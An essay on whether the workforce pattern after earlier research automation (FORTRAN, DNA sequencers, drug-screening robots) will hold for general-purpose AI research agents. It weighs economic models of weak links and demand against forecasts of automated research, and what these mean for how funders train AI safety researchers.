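# Why past research-automation precedents may not transfer to general-purpose AI research agents

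## The question and the terms it needs

Research automation means using machines for parts of scientific work that people used to do. Compilers took over the tedious work of translating human-readable code into machine instructions, DNA sequencers took over reading genetic material, and screening robots took over testing chemical compounds, thousands at a time. Each tool did one narrow job. People moved to the work that remained, above all deciding what to study and interpreting the results, and on the usual account their numbers grew. This pattern depended on there being work for people to move to. AI research agents are general-purpose systems that can take a project from the first reading to the written paper. If they also choose the questions and judge the answers, the pattern gives no reason to expect the number of human researchers to grow again.

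The question matters for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its funders have to decide how many people to train, and for what, before anyone knows whether past precedents apply to general-purpose AI research agents.

### The stages of a research project

In *AI in Science*, an economic study of how AI changes the production of knowledge, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) split a research project into four stages. A team generates a question, then an idea that might answer it, then a design specific enough to test, and then runs the test. Agrawal et al. acknowledge that this order is idealised, since a scientist may learn something while working on a design that leads her to change the question. In their model, a project's productivity is the product of the productivity of each stage, so one slow stage lowers the productivity of the whole project.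 Their running example is the search for a drug, a small molecule that will bind to a malfunctioning protein.

An ordinary week in such a laboratory shows where people have to make decisions. Suppose the team has chosen a protein and bought ten thousand compounds. A technician puts each compound into its own small well on a plastic plate, adds the protein and a dye that glows when the compound and protein bind, and reads the plates. Forty wells glow. A colleague notices that most are at the edges of their plates, where liquid evaporates faster, and has to choose between rerunning them, changing the dye and giving up on the batch. After a rerun, three compounds still glow. Someone then has to determine whether the binding is real, whether anyone has reported it before, and whether it is strong enough to justify a year of chemistry.

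The dispensing and the reading are *execution*, which means carrying out a step whose goal and method the team has already fixed. *Judgment* covers the decisions that execution leaves open, and it has three parts. Problem selection is deciding which question is worth working on, in this case which protein to study. Next-step choice is deciding, in the middle of a project, what to try next or when to stop, as the colleague did with the suspicious wells. Evaluation of results is deciding whether a finding is true, new and important enough to rely on. Researchers often call good judgment "research taste", especially in choosing problems and next steps.

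It would be convenient if the early stages were all judgment and the later ones all execution, but they are mixed throughout. The drug search might divide like this:

| Stage | Execution | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Searching the literature for proteins linked to the disease | Picking one protein over the others (problem selection) |
| Designing a test | Drawing up the plate layout | Settling which compounds to try and what will count as a hit (next-step choice) |
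| Executing it | Dispensing the liquids and reading the plates | Seeing that something looks wrong and stopping (next-step choice) |
| Interpreting | Fitting curves to the readings | Deciding whether the binding is real and matters (evaluation of results) |
| Deciding what next | Pricing the options | Rerunning, changing the dye or giving up (next-step choice) |

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, an analysis of AI agents in social science, the sociologist Zhang (2026) argues that every stage of research includes some work a researcher can delegate and some she should keep. Zhang offers this as a conceptual framework and has not tested it, but examples are easy to find. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan on why judges detain some defendants before trial and release others. An algorithm altered defendants' mug shots step by step to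 make release more likely, and people then compared the before-and-after pairs and named the differences. They named "well-groomed", which one might have guessed, and "full-faced", which people would be unlikely to spot by scanning thousands of photographs. The algorithm found the pattern and people turned it into a hypothesis, so both contributed to the single stage of finding a question.

Organisations already sort their staff along this line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the AI company uses its own models, describes a typical career there. New employees fix a fault that someone else has specified. With experience, they receive a goal and find the method, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. The company says humans still have an advantage, "for now", in picking important problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones and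 recognising dead ends, which correspond to the three parts of judgment. Anthropic sells these models, so its claims about what they can do need outside checks, but its description of the division of labour is less open to that concern.

Tasks can also be well specified or fuzzy. A task is well specified if someone can state the correct output in advance and check it easily. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success, and even experts cannot assess it reliably. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate answer with little effort and often immediately, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Execution tends to be well specified and judgment tends to be fuzzy, but the match is loose, since a clinical trial, for example, has a clear endpoint but takes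 years.

### Substitutes, complements, demand and weak links

A machine *substitutes* for a worker when it does what an employer used to pay the worker to do. It *complements* the worker when it does some tasks cheaply and so makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. The same machine can do both to the same person. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), gives the example of a lawyer whose software now reviews routine documents. She may use the free hours to work on her client's strategy, do better work at a lower price and attract more clients. Or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers to do it.

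Which of these happens depends partly on how the tasks fit together. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends the same hours on fewer tasks and does each one better, so partial automation can raise the worker's income.

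The effect of automation also depends on which tasks it removes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) point out that when automation removes the simpler parts of an occupation, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. If it removes the hardest parts instead, more people can do what remains because it needs less expertise. Past laboratory tools removed the simpler parts of research. An agent that took over judgment and left people to handle the samples would leave them with work that needs less expertise.

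Neither mechanism is enough to predict how many people will have jobs. For that, economists use the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity people want rises when the price falls by one percent. If it is above one, demand is elastic, and a cheaper product sells so much more that the industry may need additional workers even though each unit takes less labor. If it is below one, sales grow too little to offset the labor saved, and employment shrinks. James Bessen's *Automation and jobs* uses this to explain why employment in American cotton textiles rose during a century or so of steady automation and later fell. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most closets were full, and lower prices increased sales much less.

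A *weak link* is a step that limits total output no matter how much the other steps improve. In the model of economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), output cannot exceed what the scarcest task allows, even with an unlimited supply of every other task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) has an everyday example. A desktop computer today gives its user about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

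The old pattern depended on two conditions. Judgment was a weak link that only people could supply, so automating execution made their judgment more valuable, and demand for research was elastic enough to employ more of them. If agents can also supply judgment, elastic demand would still lead to far more research but would no longer protect researchers, because agents could do the additional judging as well as the additional experiments.

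Much therefore depends on whether AI complements judgment, and economists treat this point with varying caution. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, assume that cognitive tools substitute for skill in implementation and "may or may not" complement judgment, depending on the type of tool. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the bicycle model for a stronger claim, that AI strictly complements the human ability to see where improvements are possible. The cautious wording seems better for discussing research agents because it allows for a tool that can exercise judgment itself. *AI in Science* does treat human judgment as indispensable, but Agrawal and colleagues say there that this rests on an assumption that effective judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will stay hard for AI for about ten years. They do not rule out that AI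 will eventually acquire it.

### What an AI research agent is

An AI research agent is a general-purpose AI system that carries out many linked research steps by itself, from reading the literature to writing up the results. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, uses the term similarly, for tools "capable of performing research independently". Pennock argues that they cannot be authors of a paper because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions, and also rejects calling them "scientists".

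Most such systems are built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. A chatbot built on such a model answers one query at a time. An agent, as Zhang describes it, can also read and write files, run code, search databases, start copies of itself to work in parallel, and keep track of where a project stands. This tracking lets it move between stages of a project, whereas earlier software helped within one stage. Zhang sorts the automation of social science into four waves: calculation from the 1970s, data collection in the 2000s, text analysis in the 2010s, and multi-step reasoning since 2024. Zhang names work that stayed human in the first three waves, such as interpretation, design and theory, but lists what stays human in the fourth as an "open question".

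A DNA sequencer can only sequence DNA, whereas an agent can be asked to propose what a mutation does, pick a follow-up experiment and draft the paper. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* uses "pipeline automation" for automating processes that people designed, and "research automation" for automating the research process itself, including coming up with the ideas. A sequencer can only do pipeline automation, while an agent can do either, depending on how much of the work its users hand over.

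A large experiment published in November 2026 shows how much research people can now hand over to AI agents. For twelve weeks, 936 agents worked in 35 laboratories run by people. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the human operators set up the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the agents chose the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents produced 936 studies and criticised one another's work in 229 chat rooms they created.

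So people still chose the broad problems, while the agents chose the narrower ones, decided nearly all the next steps and did a good part of the evaluation. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. The setting also favoured the agents. Most of the experiments trained or probed small language models, Maier notes, so anyone could check a result by running the code. In biomedicine, people have handed over fewer of these decisions. Zitnik describes AI systems that generate hypotheses and propose experiments, some with findings that laboratories have confirmed, but hopes for a way of working in which scientists still choose which experiments to pursue while the AI keeps the record.

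### AI safety labor

AI safety labor means the people who do technical and governance work on making AI systems safe, and the hours they supply. Some test models for dangerous abilities or study their inner workings, and others draft standards and laws. Others work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The field is small, and how large it should be is unsettled, mainly because of timing.

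A doctorate commonly takes four to six years, and few people direct their own research before they finish one. Lermen (2026) collects forecasts from AI companies that have shorter timelines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Lermen cautions that these forecasters have a commercial stake in their predictions. OpenAI has since announced, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that by its own measurements it has reached the intern stage, with people still setting the research priorities. If the 2028 forecasts are even roughly right, a student who starts a doctorate now will finish it in a different labor market. But a funder who stops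 training researchers because of these forecasts will cause a shortage that takes years to fix if they turn out to be badly wrong.

Some people in the field draw the first conclusion. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports, with evident irritation, the view that most of the safety work that matters will come at "crunch time", when AI systems can do much of it themselves, so what people do today is marginal. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* explains why the opposite case is worrying. If safety researchers cannot use AI labor and the problem turns out to need a lot of work, it may need that work fast, and "humans are slow, and there aren't that many of them".

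The order in which AI takes over different kinds of research matters as much as the date. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI* describes one scenario in which AI speeds up capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, tenfold in 2030 but does not greatly speed up alignment research until 2032. The delay arises because alignment research depends on new concepts and gives fewer clear signals of success. People would do most of the safety work during those two years, and nearly all of them would need to have started training by now.

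Some advice to funders already takes a side. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) recommends that the field stop funding people for implementation and invest heavily in researchers with good taste. Africa argues that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution but will not substantially take over research taste within eighteen months. The paper dates from March 2026, so that period ends in September 2027, when a student who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 will have finished the first year.

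## What compilers, sequencers and screening robots automated, and what happened to the workers

Before 1954, programmers did by hand almost all of the translating that compilers do now. FORTRAN let them write in something close to mathematical notation, which its compiler turned into instructions for the IBM 704, a large scientific computer. IBM made FORTRAN available to every 704 site in April 1957. FORTRAN's history is better documented than that of the sequencers or the screening robots, because its builders and early users wrote down what they had expected, measured and got wrong.

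### Compilers

*Automatic Programming*, John Backus's 1958 report on the FORTRAN system his group had built at IBM, gives the example of finding the largest value of a formula over a thousand pairs of numbers. A programmer working by hand had to decide where in memory to put each number, write an instruction to fetch it, change the address in that instruction for the next pass, count the passes, and allocate the machine's three index registers, which kept track of position. In FORTRAN, the job took six statements, apart from reading in the numbers and printing the answer. On average, the compiler turned each statement into seven machine instructions.

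IBM's FORTRAN primer described the aim as "relegating the mechanics of coding and optimization to the 704". Optimization, which here means making the program run fast, was the hard part. Backus (1981) writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that programmers of the early 1950s saw their work as a creative art, and he thought they were right. Earlier attempts at automatic programming had slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and most programmers had concluded that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs. A task that now looks like clerical translation seemed to the experts then to need human inventiveness. Researchers may be making the same mistake about parts of their own work, though one case cannot show which parts.

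IBM paid for the Fortran project because programming was expensive. In 1954, a computer centre usually spent at least as much on its programmers as on the machine, and debugging used between a quarter and a half of the machine's time. If programmers took half of the budget and debugging took half of the machine's time, programming and debugging together made up three-quarters of the total cost. John Backus, who led the project, expected that share to rise as computers became cheaper.

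Users could easily check the compiler's work by running the program to see whether the answers were right, and by comparing its speed with that of a hand-written program for the same job. Backus's group believed that if FORTRAN programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, customers would probably reject the system. By 1958 users were finding that the two ran at about the same speed. Customers reported faults in the compiler by telegram, letter and telephone until late in the summer of 1957, and IBM sent out corrections on punched cards. Staff at Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory received an unlabelled deck of about 2,000 cards, guessed that it was the compiler, and tried it on a test program. The compiler first reported a missing comma in a particular statement, and the program then printed 28 pages of correct results with a few formatting errors.

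The group underestimated how much work would be left for programmers. Its preliminary report of 1954 predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which Backus later called "hopelessly optimistic". Programmers still made mistakes when writing FORTRAN, and the first version's error messages were poor. George Ryckman, who ran computer operations at General Motors Research Laboratories, recalled in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that the message for a missing parenthesis was "nonzero level reduction", which no newcomer could understand.

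People still made the decisions that came before the coding. Backus and his colleague Harlan Herrick described this division of labour in 1954, in a passage that Backus showed his audience more than twenty years later in *Transcript of Presentation*. The programmer would supply the formulas for the numerical solution, and perhaps a plan for moving data between kinds of storage, and could then demand that the machine produce the results. Someone still had to pick the problem, find a method for solving it and decide whether to believe the answer. In the terms of the previous section, the compiler automated execution, while people kept problem selection and the evaluation of results. They also kept most of next-step choice, except for the many small choices about how to arrange a calculation inside the machine.

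#### The coder's job

Ensmenger's *Multiple Meanings of a Flowchart* summarises the standard account of programming work found in many histories of computing. In that account, an analyst studied a problem and drew the solution as a flowchart, and a programmer or "coder" translated the flowchart into machine language. If offices worked this way, the compiler replaced the coder but not the analyst, much as a screening robot replaced the person who did the pipetting.

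In *The Myth of the Coder*, Bullynck and De Mol (2023) found almost no evidence in 1950s records that coder was a separate job. They trace the idea to a 1947–48 report by Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, which separated the mathematical planning of a calculation from the routine work of coding it. Goldstine had seen this division of labor succeed at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, where mathematicians designed the calculations for artillery tables and soldiers or local people with decent grades in arithmetic filled in the sheets.

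Computer users mostly did not separate programmers from coders. UNIVAC, an early computer maker, planned to do so in 1949, but by 1951 one of its staff told a customer, "We do not distinguish between programmers and coders." At a 1954 summer conference at MIT, 8 of more than 50 participants said their groups made the distinction, and only one company, Douglas Aircraft, kept to it strictly. In 1959 the US Department of Labor listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing. The list included a "coding clerk", who turned items from reports into codes for processing, but no occupation for turning flowcharts into machine instructions.

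Bullynck and De Mol think the idea of the coder as a separate job came from a sales argument. Three 1955 articles by Grace Hopper and her team account for 60 percent of the mentions of a human "coder" in trade magazines between 1954 and 1960. Hopper ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department and was promoting compilers. She admitted in 1954 that nobody had ever clearly distinguished coders from programmers, but described the coder's function as the first human operation that the computer itself would replace.

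Eight groups out of fifty suggest that some people did work mainly as coders, but job surveys and salary scales are hard to reconcile with the disappearance of a large occupation. In most places the same person had planned the calculation and coded it, and after 1957 that person spent less time coding. Because the compiler removed a task from a job, there is no headcount of coders that could show a fall.

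#### What FORTRAN saved

The best-known estimate is that FORTRAN cut the cost of programming and debugging by a factor of about four. Most IBM 704 sites did not know what programming cost them, so the estimate rests on the records of one firm, the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract. It compared the cost per working instruction across many jobs written in FORTRAN and many written in the older symbolic code. The comparison is reasonably fair because programs for the same job were about the same length in either language, although Backus does not report whether the two sets of jobs were equally difficult.

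Programming and debugging in symbolic code usually made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem. Cutting that part to a quarter of its former cost, with the rest unchanged, reduces the total by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.3. General Motors got similar results from its own measurements. Ryckman reports that programming and coding effort fell by a factor of between 5 and 10, not counting the time people spent formulating and analysing the problem. The saving was 2½ to 1 when General Motors counted people and machine time together for programming, compiling and debugging.

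FORTRAN spread quickly. Backus reports that in an April 1958 survey of 26 sites, over half used it for more than half of their problems. By that autumn some sixty sites, with 66 machines, could run it, and usage reports suggested that it produced more than half of their machine instructions.

The effect on the workforce depended more on what users did with the savings. At General Motors, programs became larger and more complex, until they could no longer be compared with the old ones. The laboratory's 15 to 20 full-time programmers had become a bottleneck, so it trained people in other departments to write their own programs in FORTRAN. By the end of 1957, FORTRAN made up 40 percent of the computer's load, and Ryckman attributes more of that to these other groups than to the conversion of old programs. IBM's company history also describes scientists and engineers putting problems to the computer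 without a programmer in between. FORTRAN therefore partly substituted for professional programmers, since engineers now did some of their work, but the engineers' new programs also added to the total amount of computing.

#### Programming and the mechanization of thought

Backus presented his 1958 report at a symposium on the mechanization of thought processes in Teddington, England. In its last section, he discusses how automatic programming relates to that subject. He defines machine thinking as information processing complex enough to produce behaviour that we would call thinking in a person. By this definition, he argues, devising an efficient program for a complex task that someone has already stated requires thinking. He concludes that compilers would improve as researchers found better ways to mechanize thought, and that users could then ask for programs "with increasing ease and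 brevity".

Backus also expected compilers to help the study of machine thinking. He thought that work on translating between languages would add to the general understanding of how to process complex information, and that programs that imitated thought would be too long to write by hand. Two of his IBM colleagues, H. Gelernter and N. Rochester, were writing a program to prove geometry theorems, which Backus expected to take 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements and compile into about 16,000 machine instructions. John McCarthy at MIT was writing a chess program. Some of these people felt that the work would be virtually impossible if they also had to deal with machine code.

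Backus expected a compiler to work only on tasks that someone had already stated. He forecast that requests would become shorter and easier, but that people would still make them. His forecast of shorter requests fits quite well with what programmers now do with AI systems, but it does not cover an agent that chooses its own hypotheses.

#### Counting programmers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers* (1958) covered the effect of computers on clerical workers and included a special report on programmers. The Census Bureau did not classify computer occupations until 1970, thirteen years after FORTRAN, so there is no census figure for programmers from before the compiler. Census and wage-survey data imply that there were about 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973, fewer than earlier reports had suggested.

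The U.S. Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology* shows that employment in all computer occupations combined grew from 450,000 in 1970 to 4.6 million in 2014, a tenfold rise, or a little over 5 percent a year. Nextgov's *Census report shows massive shifts in IT professions* (2016) lists three job categories in 1970 (programmers, computer specialists and computer analysts) and a dozen by 2010, including database administrators, web developers and network architects.

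These numbers cover many people who never wrote a program, and even the word "programmer" is too imprecise for a reliable count. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of the occupation, notes that the word covered everyone from the narrow technical coder to the influential "systems man", and calls it "more useful as a rhetorical device than as an analytical category". Participants in a trade survey, the *1969 EDP Salary Study*, had on average 35.4 data-processing employees, of whom 6.9 were programmers and 4.4 were systems analysts. About two-thirds of the staff did other work, such as punching cards and operating the machines.

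### DNA sequencers

Until the late 1980s, people read DNA sequences from bands on X-ray film. The standard method, which Frederick Sanger's group published in 1977, starts by copying the DNA in four tubes. Each tube contains a little of an altered form of one of DNA's four letters, and copying stops wherever that altered letter goes in. The tube for the letter A therefore ends up with fragments of many lengths, all ending in A. A technician loaded the four mixtures side by side on a slab of gel and ran an electric current through it, which moved shorter fragments further. Radioactive labels left dark bands on the film, and someone read the sequence from the bottom up, noting which of the four columns held the next band. One gel gave a few hundred letters per sample, and the human genome has about three billion.

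The first commercial sequencers, from Applied Biosystems, replaced the radioactive label with four coloured dyes, so all four mixtures could share one lane. A laser read the colours as the fragments passed, and software turned the colours into letters. Technicians still poured the gels until the late 1990s, when machines with thin glass tubes removed that job as well. The Human Genome Project, the international public effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, did much of its sequencing on these later machines.

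Checking a sequencer's output is a well-specified task. From 1998, software commonly gave each letter a quality score equal to −10 log₁₀ P, where P is the estimated probability that the letter is wrong, so a score of 30 means a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Laboratories also read the same stretch several times, since random errors rarely occur in the same place twice. The Human Genome Project required its finished sequence to have no more than one error in 10,000 letters. These checks do not help anyone decide whose DNA to sequence, which differences between people deserve study, or whether a difference causes a disease. Biologists and doctors continued to make those decisions.

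Sequencing costs fell the most of the three cases. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracks costs at the centres it funds, put the cost of a human-sized genome at about $95 million in September 2001, about $7 million in October 2007, roughly $1,250 in late 2015 and about $500 in 2022. Most of the fall came after 2007, when the centres replaced the Sanger method with machines that read millions of fragments at once. The institute's figures cover the labour, chemicals and equipment needed to produce the data. They leave out most of the later analysis, including working out what the variants mean, so they measure only the cost of the step that the machines automated.

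Sequencing machines eliminated the routine work of pouring gels and reading films, which in many laboratories had fallen to students and technicians. Most laboratories stopped doing their own sequencing and sent samples to a central facility or a company. Staff there prepared samples, ran the machines and watched for failures. It is unknown how many of the old gel readers moved into these jobs, because US occupational statistics don't separate sequencing staff from other biological technicians.

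The new work was in handling the data. Sequencing machines turned bioinformatics, the use of computing to store, compare and interpret biological data, from a small speciality into one that most biology departments needed. Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri, in an essay for the OECD on automation and scientific productivity, write that high-throughput sequencing created demand for new skills and even new disciplines such as bioinformatics. This is slightly overstated, because the field began before automated sequencers were on sale. GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, opened in 1982, and the field's main journal, called *Bioinformatics* since 1998, dates from 1985.

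Official numbers are missing here too, because the US classification puts bioinformatics scientists in a residual group of "all other" biological scientists. In a widely quoted 2011 estimate, the research organisation Battelle credited genomics with about 51,000 direct US jobs in 2010. The foundation of Life Technologies, the company that then owned Applied Biosystems, sponsored the estimate. The estimate also does not account for where those people would otherwise have worked, so it is evidence that genomics employed many people but not of how many jobs the sequencer added.

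### Screening robots

High-throughput screening does on an industrial scale what the small laboratory in the previous section did with ten thousand compounds. The work starts months before anyone fills a plate, when scientists choose a protein, called the target, and design an assay, a test that gives off a measurable signal when a compound affects the protein. They then shrink the assay to a drop of liquid so that it fits plates with 96, 384 or 1,536 wells. Robots copy the collection of compounds, called the library, from storage plates to test plates, add the protein and chemicals, wait a fixed time and pass each plate to a machine that measures the signal. Software compares every well with control wells on the same plate and flags those above a threshold. Staff retest the flagged compounds, test the survivors at several concentrations, and run a different kind of assay to catch compounds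 that interfere with the signal without affecting the protein. Chemists then decide which of the remaining compounds to develop.

There is a standard measure of whether an assay is good enough for robots, the Z′-factor, which dates from 1999. It compares the control wells that should give a strong signal with those that should give none:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average signals of the two sets of controls and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations, so the measure approaches 1 when the averages are far apart and the readings vary little. If the averages are 100 and 20 and the standard deviations are 5 and 3, Z′ is 1 − 24/80, or 0.7. Screeners usually accept values above 0.5.

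A good assay still produces false hits when the library is large. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the threshold is three standard deviations above the average for inactive compounds, about 0.135 percent of inactive compounds will pass by chance. A library of a million would produce about 1,350 false hits and perhaps a few hundred real ones, and someone has to separate them. Each robot step could be checked quickly, but the company cared about whether a compound would become a safe and useful medicine, and testing that took years of animal and human trials.

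*Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (Pereira and Williams, 2007) describes how Pfizer's laboratory in Groton, Connecticut, began screening synthetic compounds in 96-well plates in 1986, at 800 compounds a week, and reached 7,200 a week by 1989. By 1992, this screening supplied the starting compounds for about 40 percent of the laboratory's discovery projects. Large companies later screened tens of thousands of compounds a day.

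The output of new medicines did not keep pace with the automation of screening. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same decades, several steps in drug discovery became far cheaper. They estimate that the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. They suspect that companies overestimated how much testing huge numbers of compounds against a single protein could tell them about what a drug does in a patient. They also blame stricter regulators and the difficulty of improving on good older drugs that are now cheap. The decline started long before the robots, so they cannot have caused it, but how much worse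 it would have been without them is unknown.

Fewer people were needed to test compounds by hand, a few at a time, but companies hired people to design assays for robots, keep the compound collection in order, maintain the equipment and analyse the data. No official statistics count screening staff before and after automation, and company accounts rarely separate them from other research employees. People still chose the target, and that choice probably became more important because a screen against the wrong protein could now waste money much faster.

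### How laboratory robots multiplied routine work

*The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour* (Ribeiro, Meckin, Balmer and Shapira, 2023) found that "mundane knowledge work" persisted after robots arrived in synthetic biology, a field that designs and builds new biological parts and organisms. The study drew on laboratory observations, interviews with researchers and a survey. Scientists spent their time checking, sharing and standardising data, and preparing, repairing and supervising the robots. This differs from the usual promise of laboratory automation, that robots will do the dull work and scientists will have more time to think.

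The University of Manchester's research summary *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* names two processes. Amplification is when automation increases the labour time that manual or mental tasks need, whether the tasks are old or new. Diversification is a change in the kinds of task people do. Both occur when a robot takes over pipetting. Someone now has to program the robot, load it, notice when it drips and clean it. The robot also makes many more experiments possible, each producing data that someone has to check and put into a common format.

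Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri trace the effect to this growth in the number and types of experiments and hypotheses that a laboratory can test. The work per experiment may well fall while the total rises. They add that biologists and computer scientists had to spend time explaining themselves to each other, which is also work that the robots created.

This new routine work tended to go to early-career researchers, and it counts for little in applications for jobs and promotion, because scientific employers reward papers in prestigious journals. When a robot broke down and delayed an experiment, this mostly hurt the junior person who looked after the robot. A laboratory can therefore employ as many people as before, or more, while some of them have worse jobs. Ribeiro, in *When AI complicates our work instead of simplifying it*, extends the argument to AI and warns that processes meant to free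 people's time can generate tasks that many workers see as mundane.

The study is good evidence of how people in these laboratories spent their time, but weaker evidence about employment, because it did not compare the same laboratories' staffing before and after automation. It also covers one young field in which researchers were still learning to use the equipment, and some of the repair and supervision may disappear as the machines improve. But it does show that "people moved to judgment" is too flattering a description, since much of the work that appeared around the robots was routine. Some of that work, such as putting data into a standard format, was also well specified, and so a likely candidate for the next round of automation.

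### How much of the growth the tools caused

The workforce grew after automation in computing, and plausibly in genomics. Showing that it grew because of automation would require an estimate of what would have happened without the tool.

Employment in an occupation depends on the amount of work and the hours each unit takes. If a tool cuts the hours per program to a quarter and nothing else changes, the number of programmers also falls to a quarter. For the number to double instead, the amount of programming has to grow eightfold. Some of that growth may come from the tool, as it did when cotton cloth became cheaper in Bessen's study. The rest would have happened anyway, and headcounts alone do not show how much came from each.

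Much of the growth in computing jobs would have happened without compilers. Electronic computers were first introduced in 1946, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in the 1970s that there were more than 100,000 of them, all of which needed programs. The Census Bureau attributes the growth after 1970 to the spread of computers at home and at work. Sales of personal computers rose from 40,000 in 1976 to over 6 million in 1984, and the share of households with a computer rose from 8.2 percent in 1984 to 85 percent in 2014. Faster and cheaper chips drove much of this spread. Compilers certainly helped, since far fewer people would have bought computers that they could program only in machine code, but the census data don't show how much.

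Employers in the 1960s also wanted more programmers than they could find. *Fortune* ran a 1967 article headlined "Help Wanted: 50,000 Programmers", and Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* lists an acute shortage of programmers among the industry's long-running complaints. In a shortage, a tool that saves labour puts few people out of work, because employers have a queue of projects waiting. Compilers arrived in such a market, so their history is little evidence of what the same tool would do in a field with a fixed budget and no queue.

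Governments and charities paid for the Human Genome Project, and the budget of the US National Institutes of Health roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, as the new sequencers arrived. Biology laboratories would have hired more people in those years even without the machines. Governments also fund science partly to train scientists. Flanagan and colleagues point out that the supply of skilled researchers was a main reason for creating Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research in 1916, and for the request that led to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which shaped American research funding. When a government sets out to increase the number of researchers, growth in that number is mostly evidence that the policy worked.

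The effects of the tool and the money are also hard to separate because each attracts the other. Flanagan and colleagues describe researchers changing their topics to suit a new technique because funders and journals come to see it as the leading edge. They cite survey evidence from the 1990s that the cost of staying at that edge tends to rise faster than technology lowers it. High-throughput sequencing was one of these techniques, so it may account for some of the growth in biology funding, but nobody has a good way of saying how much.

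Drug companies increased their research budgets for decades before they adopted screening robots and continued to do so afterwards, even as each dollar produced fewer approved drugs. If a company's screening department grew, employment figures alone wouldn't show whether screening was working or the company was spending more to make up for poor results.

Comparing similar workplaces with and without FORTRAN would give better evidence, but it reached all the 704 sites at once, so they include no group without it. The closest substitute is General Motors' estimate from its own productivity measurements. Ryckman says the computer workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the laboratory's own programmers had continued in symbolic code. People who knew the site made the estimate, and it supports the idea that easier programming brought in a great deal of new work. But it measures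 the load on the machine, and much of the new programming came from engineers who already had other jobs. Ryckman does not report how many programmers the laboratory employed afterwards.

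## The case that the old pattern will hold

The employment record after FORTRAN, the sequencers and the screening robots fits the usual account of research automation but cannot prove it. Economists who expect the pattern to continue also have an argument that does not depend on headcounts. They expect judgment to remain a weak link that people supply, so cheaper execution will keep making judgment more valuable. Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built this idea into a model of the whole economy, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl have applied similar reasoning to science.

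### How weak links limit output

In Jones and Tonetti's formula for combining tasks, Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a producer can make up for less of one task with more of another.

Y = ( Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, producers use only about 3 percent more of it relative to the other, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with a huge output adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarcest tasks largely determine it.

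The formula is easiest to follow at σ = 0.5, where the exponent is −1. With two tasks, execution E and judgment J, it becomes Y = 1/(1/E + 1/J). A laboratory with one unit of each has an output of 0.5. Ten times as much execution raises output to 0.91. As execution grows without limit, output approaches 1, the amount of judgment, and only more judgment can raise that limit.

In this model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task, so a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it at least as cheaply as a worker. As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, people then put more labor into each remaining task, which raises output.

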